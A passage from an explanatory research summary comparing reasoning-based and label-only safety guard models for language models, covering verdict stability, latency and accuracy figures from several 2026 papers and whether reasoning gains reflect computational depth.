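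The reasoning guard that Na tested had in effect reached its verdict before it wrote its reasoning. When Na had it write its reasoning several more times and took the majority verdict, the result changed in only about 5 per cent of cases. A probe also gave nearly the same reading early in the reasoning as at the end.

Other comparisons are less controlled, because the guards also differ in their training:

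- *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that reasoning improves performance. It takes 0.664 seconds per example, against 0.067 without it.
- *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) covers guards that also look at images. The reasoning guard took about 10 seconds per verdict, while a guard that gives only a label took 68 milliseconds and was more accurate on models' responses.
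- *RealGuard* (2026) replaces written reasoning with hidden reasoning steps. On requests, its guard scored 82.82 in 57 milliseconds, against 80.98 in 792 milliseconds for a guard of the same size that writes its reasoning out.

These results don't refute the depth argument, because the test cases probably require little depth. In Na's experiments, a single direction in the classifier's activations separated harmful from harmless items with an AUROC of 0.926. Na expects reasoning to help where a policy has several steps or combines rules, but current benchmarks contain few such cases.

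A gain from reasoning would be consistent with the depth argument, since writing adds sequential steps, but it could have other causes. Writing also lets a model restate the policy, recall relevant facts and notice details it would otherwise miss, and it may make a rule easier to learn even if one pass could apply it. To attribute a gain to depth, researchers would have to show that it grows with the number of steps that depend on one another, and that a guard trained equally well to answer immediately can't match it. None of these comparisons sorts its cases by the number of dependent steps.
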